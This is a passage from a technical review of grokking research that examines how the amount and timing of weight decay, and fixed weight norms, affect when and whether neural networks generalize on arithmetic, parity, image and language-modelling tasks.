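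Weight decay is also only one kind of regularization. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Notsawo Junior, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) replaced it with penalties that favour sparse weights (mostly zeros) or low-rank ones (matrices with few independent directions). On tasks whose general solution has the favoured property, a small penalty produced grokking, often while the ordinary weight norm grew. These results support a weaker claim than Xu's count does: a network that has fit its data needs something to move it towards the general solution, and weight decay is one option.

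### Why the results differ

Results probably differ partly because some runs were too short. If the delay before generalization grows as 1/λ, a run with very weak decay will appear to fail at any ordinary length, and at zero decay the network depends entirely on slower influences. Manir and Rupa saw no generalization in transformers at λ = 0.01 within 400,000 steps. The mean delay at λ = 0.1 was about 203,000 steps, so under 1/λ scaling the delay at λ = 0.01 would be about two million. Their sweeps did not include zero decay, so they are better evidence that weight decay sets the timing of generalization than that generalization requires it.

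The loss function may also matter. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that ordinary cross-entropy can cause rounding errors when a network trains for a long time without regularization. Once the logit of the right answer is far enough above the others, the computer rounds the loss to exactly zero, the gradient disappears, and learning stops. Weight decay keeps the logits small enough to avoid this. Singh and colleagues used a modified loss designed to prevent the problem, and Gning and Dohmatob used squared error, which doesn't reward ever-larger outputs. Manir and Rupa used ordinary cross-entropy. Rounding can't explain everything, because Power and colleagues' run did eventually generalize. But it is a reason to distrust a failure without weight decay unless the experimenter has checked that gradients were still reaching the weights.

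The same coefficient can also have very different effects under different optimizers. The best value in Manir and Rupa's sweeps was 0.001 for their SGD networks and 5 for their transformers under AdamW, a 5,000-fold difference. Learning rates explain part of this gap, since the decay per step, ηλ, differs by a factor of only about 170. The transformers' optimum is also poorly determined, because with five seeds instead of three, the mean delay was 50,800 steps at both λ = 1 and λ = 5. Still, a weight decay of 0.01 was far too strong for the SGD networks and too weak to have a visible effect on the transformers.

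Even with weight decay, architecture can determine whether a network generalizes. At a weight decay of 0.002, Manir and Rupa's two-layer networks generalized in four of five runs and their plain four-layer networks in none. Their eight-layer networks, with added normalization and shortcut connections between layers, generalized in three of five. So weight decay is not sufficient, and the evidence that it is strictly necessary holds only for particular tasks and training lengths. On small arithmetic tasks with ordinary training, it makes generalization much faster, often by enough to determine whether generalization appears before training ends.

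### Removing weight decay after generalization

Xu tested whether a general solution lasts without weight decay by resuming training from a checkpoint where the parentheses network had already generalized. One branch kept weight decay at 1, and the others removed, halved or doubled it. The linear fit in the table measures how well a weighted sum of the network's internal signals predicts nesting depth, where 1 is perfect.

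| Weight decay after the branch | Test accuracy | Weight norm | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (removed) | 0.973 | 40.4 | 0.987 |
| 0.5 | 0.972 | 17.7 | 0.898 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.982 | 15.3 | 0.851 |
| 2 | 0.985 | 14.3 | 0.709 |

Removing the decay lowered test accuracy by less than one percentage point, and halving it lowered accuracy by as much, so the drop may have little to do with how much decay remained. The norm, however, grew to 2.6 times its value in the unchanged branch. Golatkar and colleagues found much the same when they removed weight decay late in the training of image classifiers.

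Without weight decay, a linear readout of the depth became much more accurate, while a small nonlinear readout recovered the depth equally well in every branch. Xu concludes that weight decay compresses the internal representation after generalization and that the learned rule does not depend on it. Linear fit would be an unreliable way to tell generalizing networks from memorizing ones. In a separate comparison, a memorizing network had a better linear fit than a generalizing one (0.95 against 0.71). Removing weight decay therefore made the general network look more like a memorizing one on this measure, even though it kept generalizing.

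Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, similarly found that changing the learning rule can reorganize a network internally while its accuracy stays high. They took networks that had already generalized and trained them for another 30,000 epochs under a rule that evens out the learning signal across neurons. The computation spread over many more neurons, and test accuracy stayed above 0.95 throughout. A network with steady test accuracy still generalizes, but its weights may have changed a great deal.

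### Late collapse

Xu's result doesn't show how long a general solution lasts without weight decay. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (Prakash and Martin, 2025) found that networks can lose it over ten million steps of training. Prakash and Martin trained a three-layer network on 1,000 handwritten digits without weight decay, with starting weights eight times their usual size. Test accuracy began to climb after about 100,000 steps, peaked at around one million and then fell to about 0.5, still well above the 0.1 expected from guessing among ten digits. Training accuracy stayed perfect throughout the decline. In a control with a weight decay of 0.01, test accuracy fell slightly after the peak and then held steady.

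Under AdamW, a weight decay of 0.01 is negligible only over a short run. At the experiment's learning rate of 0.0005, a weight with no gradient halves about every 139,000 steps, or about 72 times in ten million steps.

Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, extended the work to a transformer trained on addition modulo 113. Its average test accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.68, again with perfect training accuracy. This shows that a network can lose a general solution to the arithmetic task even when the training data doesn't change. But they don't report the weight decay for these runs, so the result doesn't show that a lack of weight decay caused the drop.

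In the one transformer examined closely, the rule was still present after the collapse. The same frequencies stood out in the network's weights as before, and the right sum still received the highest score when averaged over all pairs. But the frequencies were much less distinct from the background. The most prominent one held 22% of the energy in the input weights at the peak and only 2% after the collapse, when test accuracy was 0.60. The general part of the network seems to have survived alongside something that often overrode it.

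These results are compatible with Xu's. Xu removed weight decay after the network had formed its rule, whereas the digit networks never had any. The tasks, architectures and starting weights also differ. Most importantly, Xu does not say how long training continued after the branch, while the digit networks trained for about nine million steps past their peak, and a solution that seems permanent over a few thousand steps could still fail over a few million.

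Growth in the norm does not explain the difference by itself. When Prakash and Martin repeated the digit experiment with starting weights four times their usual size, the average norm rose from 16.8 in the phase with the best accuracy to 27.6 in the phase of collapse. This 1.6-fold increase was smaller than the one in Xu's network, which did not collapse. Slow damage may occur because Adam's steps need not shrink as the training loss approaches zero. The weights can then keep changing for millions of steps after the network has nothing left to learn, with no decay to pull them back. No experiment has yet separated this effect from the other differences. A direct test would copy a generalizing digit network at its peak accuracy and train the copies for millions of steps, with and without decay.

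### Both solutions in one network

In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) corrupted some of the training labels on modular arithmetic tasks. Some networks memorized the wrong labels and also learned the general rule, so they matched every training label and answered all the unseen pairs correctly.

On these tasks, some neurons serve the rule and others store the exceptions. Only the neurons that serve the rule have weights that vary periodically across the numbers. When Doshi and colleagues deleted the non-periodic neurons, accuracy on the wrong labels fell and accuracy on the correct ones improved.

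Weight decay affected memorized and general answers differently. With enough of it, networks first reached high training and test accuracy and later stopped fitting the wrong labels. If 30% of the labels are wrong, training accuracy then falls from 100% to about 70%, because the rule's answers don't match the wrong labels. We would expect this from circuit efficiency, since storing each wrong label adds to the weight norm, while one rule covers all the correct labels. The result is also more informative than anything in Xu's removal experiment, because it separates memorized answers from general ones within a single network. But it depends on planting the wrong labels before training, and Doshi and colleagues compared whole runs with different amounts of regularization instead of branching from one checkpoint.

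### Does surviving removal identify a general solution?

Xu did not test how memorized solutions respond to removing weight decay. The memorizing networks in the study had trained without weight decay from the start, so there was none to remove. A test would require switching off weight decay in a network that had trained with it and was still on its plateau, and keeping it off for as long as in the generalizing branch.

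Removing weight decay is probably a poor test of whether a network has learned a general solution. Networks trained without weight decay usually keep perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy for as long as they are observed. A memorized solution would therefore probably survive the removal too, so survival would be weak evidence of a general one. A collapse would also be hard to interpret, because the digit networks had generalized before they collapsed.

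Xu also judged survival by test accuracy, which directly measures generalization. Without held-out data, the experimenter would have to rely on training accuracy, which stayed perfect in the digit networks even as they lost the ability to recognize new digits.

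## What do brief changes in weight decay and fixed weight norms show before generalization?

Removing weight decay from a network that already generalizes reveals little about how it came to generalize. Two groups have intervened earlier, during the plateau before generalization. One changed the weight decay slightly for a short time, and the other held the weight norm fixed. Both then measured how long the network took to generalize.

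### Pulses throughout the plateau

Lin and Wang applied weight-decay pulses to 70 runs on three tasks. In parity matching, the network receives two numbers from 0 to 47 and decides whether they have the same parity (both odd or both even). In sparse parity, it receives 50 bits and decides whether the sum of three particular bits is odd, without being told which three. The third task is addition modulo 67.

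| Task | Training examples | Normal weight decay | Runs | Pulse start times | Branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity matching | 304 (267 distinct) | 5.0 | 30 | 8,119 | 81,190 |
| Sparse parity | 550 | 1.5 | 24 | 8,975 | 89,750 |
| Modular addition | 570 | 2.0 | 16 | 6,832 | 68,320 |
| Total | | | 70 | 23,926 | 239,260 |

Every batch contained the whole training set, so one epoch was one step. The pulses started every 25 epochs, from the point where training accuracy first reached 100% until 1,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 95%. At each start time, Lin and Wang made ten branches from the full saved state, raising the weight decay by 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 or 0.25 in five of them and lowering it by the same amounts in the other five. After 500 epochs, each branch returned to the normal weight decay and continued training, up to epoch 40,000 if necessary.

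These changes are small. On parity matching, even the strongest pulse changes the weight decay by only 5%. At the learning rate of 0.001, adding 0.25 to the weight decay for 500 steps shrinks a weight that receives no gradient by a further 12%, and adding 0.05 shrinks it by a further 2.5%.

The outcome is the shift in generalization time,

ΔT = T(branch) − T(unchanged run),

where T is the first epoch at which test accuracy reaches a chosen threshold, such as 90%. If the unchanged run gets there at epoch 9,000 and a branch at epoch 8,970, the shift is −30. Plotting the shifts for every start time and strength gives what Lin and Wang call a response map.

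In an example run on parity matching, the network fit its training data by epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy at about epoch 9,600. Brief changes in weight decay, or pulses, that started before about epoch 5,000 made generalization earlier or later with no consistent relation to their size or direction. Between epochs 5,000 and 5,500, a lasting pattern began to form in which larger increases in weight decay made the network generalize earlier and larger decreases made it generalize later. Test accuracy was still at chance then and would not reach 90% for roughly another 4,000 epochs.

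To compare runs, Lin and Wang fitted a straight line to the five shifts on each side and calculated R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for. Five points in random order give an average R² of 1/4, so they used a corrected version, (R² − 1/4)/(3/4), which averages 0 for random order and equals 1 for a perfect line. The average corrected R² over the 30 parity-matching runs rose during the plateau and came close to 1 near the end. In the other two tasks, responses also became ordered before test accuracy rose, though on different time scales.

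Drift in the weight norm does not explain the change in linearity. On parity matching, the norm stayed within about 4% of its value when the network fit the training data for the whole plateau, and its changes had almost no correlation with the changes in linearity (median −0.03 across runs). Weight decay was still pulling the weights towards zero at every step, but the gradient pushed them outwards by about as much.

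Measurements of the network's current computation also did not show the change. In four of the parity-matching runs, Lin and Wang kept only the part of the output that follows the parity rule, much as Nanda and colleagues had kept five frequencies. The test loss of this part stayed near chance until about 50 epochs before the full network's test loss began to fall. Thousands of epochs earlier, when the network showed almost no sign of computing the rule, the pulses had revealed a difference in how it would respond to further training.

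### Where the branches end up

Lin and Wang also checked whether the pulses led to different solutions. They compared each branch with the unchanged run, taking each when it first reached 95% test accuracy, and measured the test loss at 51 points along the line between them. The loss barrier was often large after early pulses and fell towards zero as the pulses moved later. On parity matching, it dropped at about the time the responses became ordered, but on modular addition it was already low well before that, so the barrier can fall before the responses become ordered.

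An early pulse can therefore send the network to a different region of weights, while a late one mostly changes when the network reaches the region it was already heading for. The unordered early shifts resemble the divergence that Kwok and colleagues produced with tiny nudges. If the same sensitivity to small changes is the cause, weight decay has no special role early on, and a placebo branch would show the same scatter, but Lin and Wang did not run one.

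Late pulses also leave less time for a branch to drift away, which could lower the barriers by itself. In three runs, Lin and Wang compared a pulse that started just as the responses became ordered with one that started 500 epochs earlier, and followed the branches for several thousand epochs. In a two-dimensional projection of the direction of training, the branches from the earlier pulses left the unchanged run's path, while those from the later pulses mostly stayed on it. This makes lack of time a less likely explanation, although three runs viewed in two dimensions are limited evidence.

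We would expect the late responses if weight decay slowly moves a network along a surface of solutions that all fit the training data, as in the theory of Boursier and colleagues. If the speed is proportional to the weight decay λ, a pulse that adds Δλ for τ epochs should bring generalization forward by about τΔλ/λ epochs. For the strongest pulse, this is 25 epochs on parity matching, 83 on sparse parity and 63 on modular addition. The formula accounts for the order and the straight lines. However, we cannot use R² to test the predicted sizes, because a line can fit equally well whatever its slope.

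An experiment with L1 regularization, a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, repeated only part of the pattern. Lin and Wang trained networks on addition modulo 97 and changed the penalty by 15 to 75% for 500 steps. Even when the change came before test accuracy rose, a stronger penalty made generalization earlier and a weaker one made it later. But the shifts followed the order of the penalty strengths only close to generalization, even though these pulses were proportionally much larger than the weight-decay pulses. The test-loss barrier was near zero for most of the plateau, so it could not fall much, but the training-loss barrier collapsed late.

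### No pulses on runs that never generalize

All 70 unchanged runs generalized, and Lin and Wang had selected most of them by strict criteria. On parity matching, 105 of 1,000 runs qualified. On sparse parity, where they also required test accuracy to rise without dipping, 24 of 508 did. Only the 16 modular-addition runs were unselected. Their response maps were particularly consistent, which suggests that selection did not create the pattern.

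Neither the main text nor the appendix reports pulses on runs that never generalize, so an experimenter cannot yet use an ordered response to tell whether a network will generalize. Including such runs would require a different outcome measure, because ΔT is undefined when the unchanged run never generalizes. Test loss a fixed number of steps after the pulse would work for both kinds of run.

It is also unclear which runs really fail. The original parity-matching runs lasted 10,000 epochs, but the branches could continue to epoch 40,000. Some of the 823 runs that ended below 95% may have needed more training.

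In some parity-matching runs, many branches had not reached 95% by epoch 40,000, although the unchanged run reached it within 10,000. Changing weight decay by at most 5% for 500 epochs delayed generalization at least fourfold in these branches. Lin and Wang treat them as missing data and calculate linearity only where all five branches on a side reach the threshold, so the averages leave out the pulses that disrupted training most.

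### Holding the weight norm fixed

Truong and colleagues made a much stronger change in experiments with a two-layer network, trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 59 with a weight decay of 1. In ordinary training, the weight norm rose while the network memorized, peaked at around step 340 and then fell under weight decay. The network generalized when the norm was about 54.6, which they call the critical norm. This value barely depended on the amount of data, ranging from 54.8 to 56.4 in separate runs on 30 to 65% of the table. This consistency suggests that the norm has to reach a threshold before a network can generalize.

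To test this directly, Truong and colleagues clamped the weight norm at 0.85, 1.00, 1.15 or 1.30 times the critical norm, starting at a fixed step after memorization. They combined each norm with four learning rates and ran 16 seeds of each combination for up to 30,000 steps. The table gives the median number of steps to 90% test accuracy.

| Norm relative to critical norm | Learning rate 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
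|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 916 | 697 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 2,891 | 1,961 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 12,317 | 10,221 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | 23,168 | 19,501 | 16,893 |

Networks generalized with the norm clamped at each of four values, so generalization requires neither the critical norm nor a falling norm. The critical norm is the value that the falling norm happens to have reached by the time an unclamped network generalizes.

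The clamp also cancels almost all of weight decay's effect. Weight decay multiplies all the weight matrices by the same factor, 0.999 per step at the lowest learning rate, and the clamp then scales them back up. The only remaining effect is that each gradient step is about 0.1% larger relative to the weights. So after the clamp began, these networks generalized almost without weight decay. This is further evidence that a general solution can form without it, as long as something else keeps the norm from growing.

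### The delay law and its limits

At a learning rate of 0.001, the time to generalize grows roughly exponentially with the norm:

T ∝ e^(αρ)

where ρ is the clamped norm divided by the critical norm. A finer set of clamps between ρ = 0.85 and 1.25 gave α = 7.64. Across four sizes of addition table, with moduli from 41 to 71, a single exponent of about 7.5 fitted well. Raising the norm from 1.00 to 1.15 should therefore lengthen the time by a factor of e^(7.5 × 0.15) = e^1.125, or about 3.1. The measured medians, 4,077 and 13,426 steps, give a factor of 3.3.

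The law works less well at higher learning rates. At 0.008, going from 0.85 to 1.00 doubled the median time, but going from 1.00 to 1.15 multiplied it by 6.4. A single exponent would give the same factor for both. The learning rate itself mattered less than the norm over the ranges tested: raising it eightfold shortened the median by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2, depending on the norm. (Whether the norm acts in its own right or through the effective learning rate is a matter of dispute.)

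The law also fails at both ends of the range of norms. Raising the norm from 1.15 to 1.30 should multiply the delay by another 3.1, to about 41,000 steps, but the median was 27,925. That median is slightly too low because a few seeds had not generalized by step 30,000. Truong and colleagues repeated the runs at 1.30 with a limit of 160,000 steps, and every seed generalized. The delay was 71% of the predicted value for modulus 59 and only 39% for modulus 41. At a norm of 0.85, networks trained on the smallest table, with modulus 31, did not generalize in the allotted time, possibly because their weights were too small for the general solution to form efficiently.

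Truong and colleagues at first mistook the exponential delay for an upper limit on the norm at which networks can generalize. With a learning rate of 0.001 and runs of 10,000 steps, networks at the critical norm typically generalize and those 15% above it do not, so the critical norm looks like the limit. With 20,000 steps, the limit seems to lie between 1.15 and 1.30 times the critical norm, and with 30,000 steps, networks typically generalize at every norm tested. Under the exponential law, doubling the length of a run raises the highest norm at which networks generalize by only ln 2/7.5, or about 9% of the critical norm, so someone who only doubled the run length could easily conclude that the limit was real. A true upper limit could still exist above 1.30 times the critical norm, where there are no measurements.

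### Whether the norm itself causes the delay

Rescaling the weights at every step might itself slow learning. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) tests this with four branches from one state saved between memorization and generalization. One branch trained freely, and the other three were rescaled to hold the norm at its saved value, at 1.15 times that value, or at that value divided by 1.15. The branch at the higher norm took 3.36 times as long to generalize as the one at the saved norm for modulus 59, and 3.27 times as long for modulus 97. The delay rose with the norm in all twelve seeds for both moduli. Since all three branches were rescaled in the same way, the difference came from the value of the norm and not from the rescaling.

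According to the paper, the weight norm acts through the scale of the logits when the loss is cross-entropy. Once the network fits its training data, larger logits leave less loss to reduce. This can't be the whole mechanism, because the size of Adam's updates depends little on the overall size of the gradient.

Another objection is that clamping the norm is just a form of regularization. Truong and colleagues accept this for low norms, where the clamped networks generalized no faster than unclamped ones with stronger weight decay. For high norms, they argue that no weight-decay setting puts a network in the same slow state. But they compared only decays from 1 to 8, all at least as strong as the normal value. They also report that networks with a weight decay of 0.3 generalized at a norm of about 63, almost exactly the norm of the clamp at 1.15. Weaker decay can therefore reach this norm,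 but the comparison doesn't show whether it produces the same delay.

The exponential law applies only while the norm is stuck. For ordinary training, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derived a much gentler relation:

delay ≈ (1/γ) · ln(V_mem/V_post)

Here V_mem and V_post are the squared norms at memorization and after generalization, and γ is the fraction by which the squared norm shrinks per step. In ten runs on addition modulo 97, γ was about 0.0014, and the formula predicted an average delay of 1,251 steps, compared with a measured 1,000. Doubling the squared norm at memorization adds ln 2/0.0014, or about 500 steps, to the predicted delay. In the clamp experiment, holding the norm 15% too high added more than 9,000 steps. The clamped network had to find the general solution without reducing its excess norm, which an unclamped network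 can do quickly.

### Networks with normalization layers

The results differ in networks with LayerNorm, a common normalization layer. Truong and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with LayerNorm and found no consistent total norm at generalization. Only the norm of the last weight matrix, which turns the normalized signals into logits, was roughly constant. Clamping that norm above its usual value delayed generalization by at most a factor of two, and clamping earlier weights had a similar effect.

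When they removed LayerNorm, the exponential delay returned and was steeper. The median times at 0.85, 1.00 and 1.15 times the critical norm were 718, 6,608 and 73,966 steps. Under the fitted exponent of 15.45, the time should grow by a factor of about 10 for each 0.15 increase in that ratio, and the measured factors are 9.2 and 11.2. In earlier runs limited to 30,000 steps, the highest of these norms had again seemed to prevent generalization.

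The results also depend on the task. On sparse parity, networks held at a high norm behaved like unclamped networks with weak weight decay, so ordinary training could also reach the state that the clamp produced. The norm at generalization also varied with the amount of training data, unlike in the addition task.

Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, reports no significant effect from capping the weight norm once, at its median value for that seed. The experiment differs from the clamp in two important ways, since it used a four-layer transformer with LayerNorm and did not hold the norm at the cap afterwards. The main outcome was how much the attention heads, the units that choose which inputs to combine, came to differ from one another. Capping the norm reduced the peak difference by 0.017 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 0.036 to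 an increase of 0.0005. In another group of runs, resetting two of the eight heads reduced it by 0.038.

Verma concludes that the structure of the heads matters more than the size of the weights, but the evidence is mixed. The difference between resetting and capping was clear at the stronger of the two weight decays tested, although its interval included zero when Verma pooled both decays. All the runs Verma analysed generalized, with or without an intervention. Given the results of Truong and colleagues, we would expect a single cap to have little effect on timing, especially in a network with LayerNorm, so Verma's experiment does not contradict those results.

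### Pulses compared with a single rescaling

When Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights once, to between 0.70 and 1.30 times the critical norm, the median generalization time stayed within about 15% of the unclamped value. Holding the norm between 0.90 and 1.15 times the critical norm changed it by a factor of 7.3. The weak effect of a single rescaling is surprising because weight decay also rescales the weights, and Lin and Wang's brief pulses of it had orderly effects. Adding 0.25 to the weight decay for 500 steps amounts to multiplying the weights by 0.88 through 500 small reductions, with a gradient step after each one.

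The two results may differ mainly because the researchers counted different things as an effect. Lin and Wang looked for a consistent order and could time generalization to a single epoch. The drift calculation above predicts that their strongest pulse on parity matching would shift generalization by 25 epochs. That is 0.3% of a 9,600-epoch run, far too small to count as an effect in the other experiment.

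The effect of a single rescaling may also be about as large as we should expect. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, weight decay alone would need ln(1.30/0.70)/0.001, or about 620 steps, to shrink the norm from the highest rescaled value to the lowest. If rescaling only adds or removes those steps, the slowest and fastest networks should differ by about 15% when generalization takes around 4,000 steps. The measured difference was about 20%. On this view, pulses and single rescalings both shift the timing of generalization modestly, and the clamp has a large effect because it acts for thousands of steps.

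The calculation is rough because the gradient also changes the norm, and on parity matching it almost cancelled the decay. A sudden rescaling might also have effects that a gradual one does not, since the gradient cannot compensate while it happens. The question remains unresolved because the two experiments used different tasks, networks and weight decays. An experimenter could settle it by running three branches from the same state late in the plateau, one with a 500-step pulse, one with a single rescaling by 0.88 and one with a clamp that ends after 500 steps, and recording the exact step at which each one generalizes.

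## Does the timing of weight decay decide which solution a network reaches?

Pulses and clamps during the plateau mostly changed how soon a network generalized. Other researchers have applied weight decay at different stages of training and compared the finished networks to see whether timing also affects which solution a network reaches. They often use the biological term "critical period" for an early stage when a temporary deficit does permanent damage.

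### Image classifiers

Golatkar and colleagues raised the question by training two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and All-CNN, for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Removing weight decay after about epoch 100 did not measurably hurt performance. Introducing it 50 epochs late raised ResNet-18's test error from about 5% to 7%, roughly the same as with no decay. When they applied decay for only 50 epochs, test accuracy rose by 1.92 percentage points if decay began at the start of training, 1.39 if it began at epoch 25, and 0.24 if it began at epoch 50. The networks fit their training images regardless of when decay was applied.

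The networks' weights kept moving after each switch, so the networks were not stuck by epoch 50. In a two-dimensional projection of the training paths, networks whose weight decay was removed at epoch 25 or 50 finished in different regions, while those whose decay was removed at epoch 75 or later finished at different points in the same region. Golatkar and colleagues conclude that early decay steers a network towards a region with many good solutions, and that it matters little which of these the network then reaches.

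The amount of decay may be a simpler explanation than its timing, because the falling learning rate weakened the decay as training went on. A run with constant λ had received 78% of its total decay by epoch 50 and 95% by epoch 100, so delaying decay by 50 epochs removed far more of it than stopping at epoch 100. The window that opened at epoch 25 applied 47% as much decay as the first window and produced 72% of its gain. For the window that opened at epoch 50, the figures were 22% and 13%. The experiment can't separate the effects of amount and timing because both changed together.

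Golatkar and colleagues found a similar pattern with a learning rate that dropped tenfold every 60 epochs. But that schedule applies 90% of the decay in the first 60 epochs, so it has the same problem.

### How early decay could have a lasting effect

In *Understanding Decoupled and Early Weight Decay*, Bjorck, Weinberger and Gomes (2020) repeated the comparison with the same settings and extended it to a third network and dataset. Early decay again worked about as well as constant decay, and late decay about as badly as none. They noticed that the weight norm grows mostly at the start of training. Early decay prevents this growth, and the norm then stays low. Late decay has to undo growth that has already happened, which takes many epochs.

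A lower weight norm raises the effective learning rate. According to *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018), networks with batch normalization lose 90% of their effective learning rate over the first 50 epochs if they train without weight decay. With decay, the effective rate stays roughly constant between scheduled drops in the learning rate.

To test this explanation, Bjorck and colleagues trained networks without weight decay and rescaled their weights after every epoch to match the norm of a network trained with decay. The rescaled networks roughly reproduced the learning curves of the different decay schedules, which is good evidence that decay acts through the norm here.

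However, a low norm doesn't help equally at all times. In Golatkar and colleagues' experiment, the networks with weight decay in the first 50 epochs generalized better than those with decay from epoch 25 to 75, even though they ended with a higher norm and so a lower effective learning rate. The average effective learning rate over the first 100 epochs also correlated more strongly with final accuracy than the average over the last 100 (0.96 versus 0.85), but both correlations were high, so this comparison adds little evidence.

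The timing effect also appears without batch normalization, where the formula for the effective learning rate is no longer exact. It may not require a complicated network. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports critical periods in networks without nonlinear activations, and the effects depend on the number of layers and the structure of the data. However, that work concerns temporary deficits in the data, so it supports the general idea of a critical period more than any claim about weight decay.

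Bjorck and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize. The weight norm barely grew, and they suggest that the timing of decay might matter only on data a network can generalize from. But on CIFAR-10 they had to start training at a tenth of the usual learning rate for the network to fit the shuffled labels, and the lower rate alone would slow the norm's growth.

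### Equal amounts of decay in language models

A cleaner test would apply the same amount of decay at each stage of training. Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues did this in *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026), using language models with 162 million to 1.4 billion weights. They trained with Muon, an optimizer that gives each weight matrix an update of nearly fixed size, and kept the learning rate constant for the first 90% of training. In the 162-million-weight model, each window of decay lasted 320 of the 3,200 steps, long enough for decay to shrink a weight with no gradient by 62%. The table gives the change in final loss on held-out text compared with no decay, in nats (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms).

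| Window opens at | Change in final loss |
|---|---|
| Start of training | −0.0177 |
| 20% of training | −0.0241 |
| 60% of training | +0.0063 |

Weight decay helped in the early windows and hurt in the late one, even though the amount was equal. The same pattern appeared in models with 405 million and 1.4 billion weights. This is the strongest evidence that the timing itself matters, although most of the configurations had only one seed.

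Part of the late window's harm could come from having less time to recover. In one run of the largest of these three models, decay over the first 44% of training left the loss 0.26 nats higher than with no decay when the decay ended. The model caught up only at 73% of training and finished 0.0275 nats lower, giving the correct next token about 2.8% more probability on (geometric) average. In the 405-million-weight model, the late window still hurt when Arefin and colleagues gave every window the same number of steps after removal. But its recovery period included the final fall in the learning rate, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

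The weight norm accounted for most of the effect here too. At the end of an early window of training, Arefin and colleagues took a network trained without weight decay and rescaled its matrices to the smaller norms of a network trained with it. This single rescaling produced 96% of the final benefit in the smallest model and 91% in the next smallest. In the grokking experiments, training soon undid a single rescaling, but in the language models no decay followed, and the difference in norm lasted until the end of training.

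Smaller norms do not explain why late decay hurts, since a late window shrinks the weights by the same factor as an early one. The benefit of early decay also depends on the set-up. With AdamW, early decay helped at 162 million weights and hurt at 405 million, though the AdamW runs also differed from the Muon runs in learning rate, warmup and the decay values tried. The experiments measure loss on new text after training on web text with no repeated data. They show that timing affects how well a model predicts, but not whether timing determines if the model memorizes or generalizes.

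### Composing permutations

In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, Ali (2026) used a task that makes the two solutions easier to tell apart. There are 16 keys and eight fixed random permutations of them. The network receives a key and two permutations, and must apply the permutations in order. If the first sends key 3 to key 9 and the second sends 9 to 14, the answer is 14. Of the 64 ordered pairs of permutations, 45 were for training and 19 for testing, which makes 720 training examples and 304 test examples. Every permutation appears in training, so a network can answer the test pairs if it has learned the permutations and how to combine them, but not if it has only stored an answer for each training pair and key.

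Ali trained a two-layer transformer for 20,000 steps with AdamW and varied when a 5,000-step window of weight decay occurred. The weight decay coefficient multiplied by the number of steps was 20 in every condition with decay.

| Steps with decay | Weight decay λ | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0 to 5,000 | 0.004 | 0.15 |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.93 |
| 15,000 to 20,000 | 0.004 | 0.74 |
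| 0 to 20,000 | 0.001 | 0.91 |

Weight decay windows that opened between steps 2,500 and 12,500 gave 0.85 to 0.93. Shorter windows with stronger decay (2,000 steps at λ = 0.01) gave 0.10 early in training, 0.85 in the middle and 0.50 late. Ali concludes that weight decay during a limited window of training determines whether the network memorizes or reasons, and that decay outside this window has essentially no effect.

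The results for late weight decay don't fit this conclusion. Ali's summary lists chance accuracy, 0.15, for a network with weight decay only in the last 5,000 steps, but the detailed results give 0.74. Until step 15,000, that network had trained without decay, like the ones that finished at 0.15. So weight decay could still change the outcome three quarters of the way through the run.

### Does early decay do nothing, or does it do harm?

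A finer scan casts doubt on Ali's claim that decay in the first quarter of training does "literally nothing". Decay from step 0 to 5,000 gave 0.15, decay from 100 to 5,100 averaged 0.61 with large differences between seeds, and decay from 400 to 5,400 gave 0.93. The first and last windows share 4,600 steps, so the difference in their results must come from the first 400 steps, when only the failing network had decay, or from steps 5,000 to 5,400, when only the successful one did.

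Harm in the first 400 steps seems the more likely explanation. Ali found that, with starting weights of this size, constant decay of 0.003 or more reduced accuracy on unseen pairs to near the no-decay level, and the windows used 0.004. Constant decay of 0.001 also covers the first 400 steps but gave accuracy of 0.91, so weak early decay seems harmless. Strong decay at the start may prevent the network from learning something it needs later. Even 400 steps is a substantial amount of training, since at 128 examples per step the network goes through its training set about 71 times.

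Still, every successful window in the scan continued past step 5,000, so decay may have to be on after that point. Testing two more windows, one from step 0 to 5,400 and one from 400 to 5,000, would show which explanation is right. Only the second should succeed if early decay causes the failures, and only the first if decay has to continue past step 5,000.

It is also unclear how strong the decay was. Under the update rule that Ali gives, a 5,000-step window at a learning rate of 0.003 shrinks a weight with no gradient by only 6%. It would be surprising if such a small change made the difference between near-total failure and success, and the code may apply decay more strongly than the rule suggests. With SGD and a learning rate of 0.1, the same rule shrinks such a weight by 86%. The pattern of results in that version was similar, with 0.32 for the early window and 0.99 for the window from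 step 5,000 to 10,000.

Most conditions had three seeds, which is too few to measure the smaller differences reliably. Constant decay gave 0.91 in one experiment and 0.77 in another with the same settings, so the gap between 0.93 and 0.91 is not meaningful, and even 0.74 for the last window may not be clearly worse. The gap between 0.15 and 0.93 is much too large to attribute to this variation.

With four layers instead of two, decay in the early window again gave the same result as no decay, about 0.10. The middle windows gave 0.46 to 0.54, the late window 0.43, and constant decay only 0.15. Ali takes the low result for constant decay as a sign that decay outside the window does damage. But constant decay was also only a quarter as strong as windowed decay, and a deeper network may need stronger decay.

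### The two-timescale theory

Ali explains the window using a simplified model with two parts. For key k and permutations i and j, it outputs

M_ij e_k + (u_jᵀ W₂ u_i) W₁ e_k

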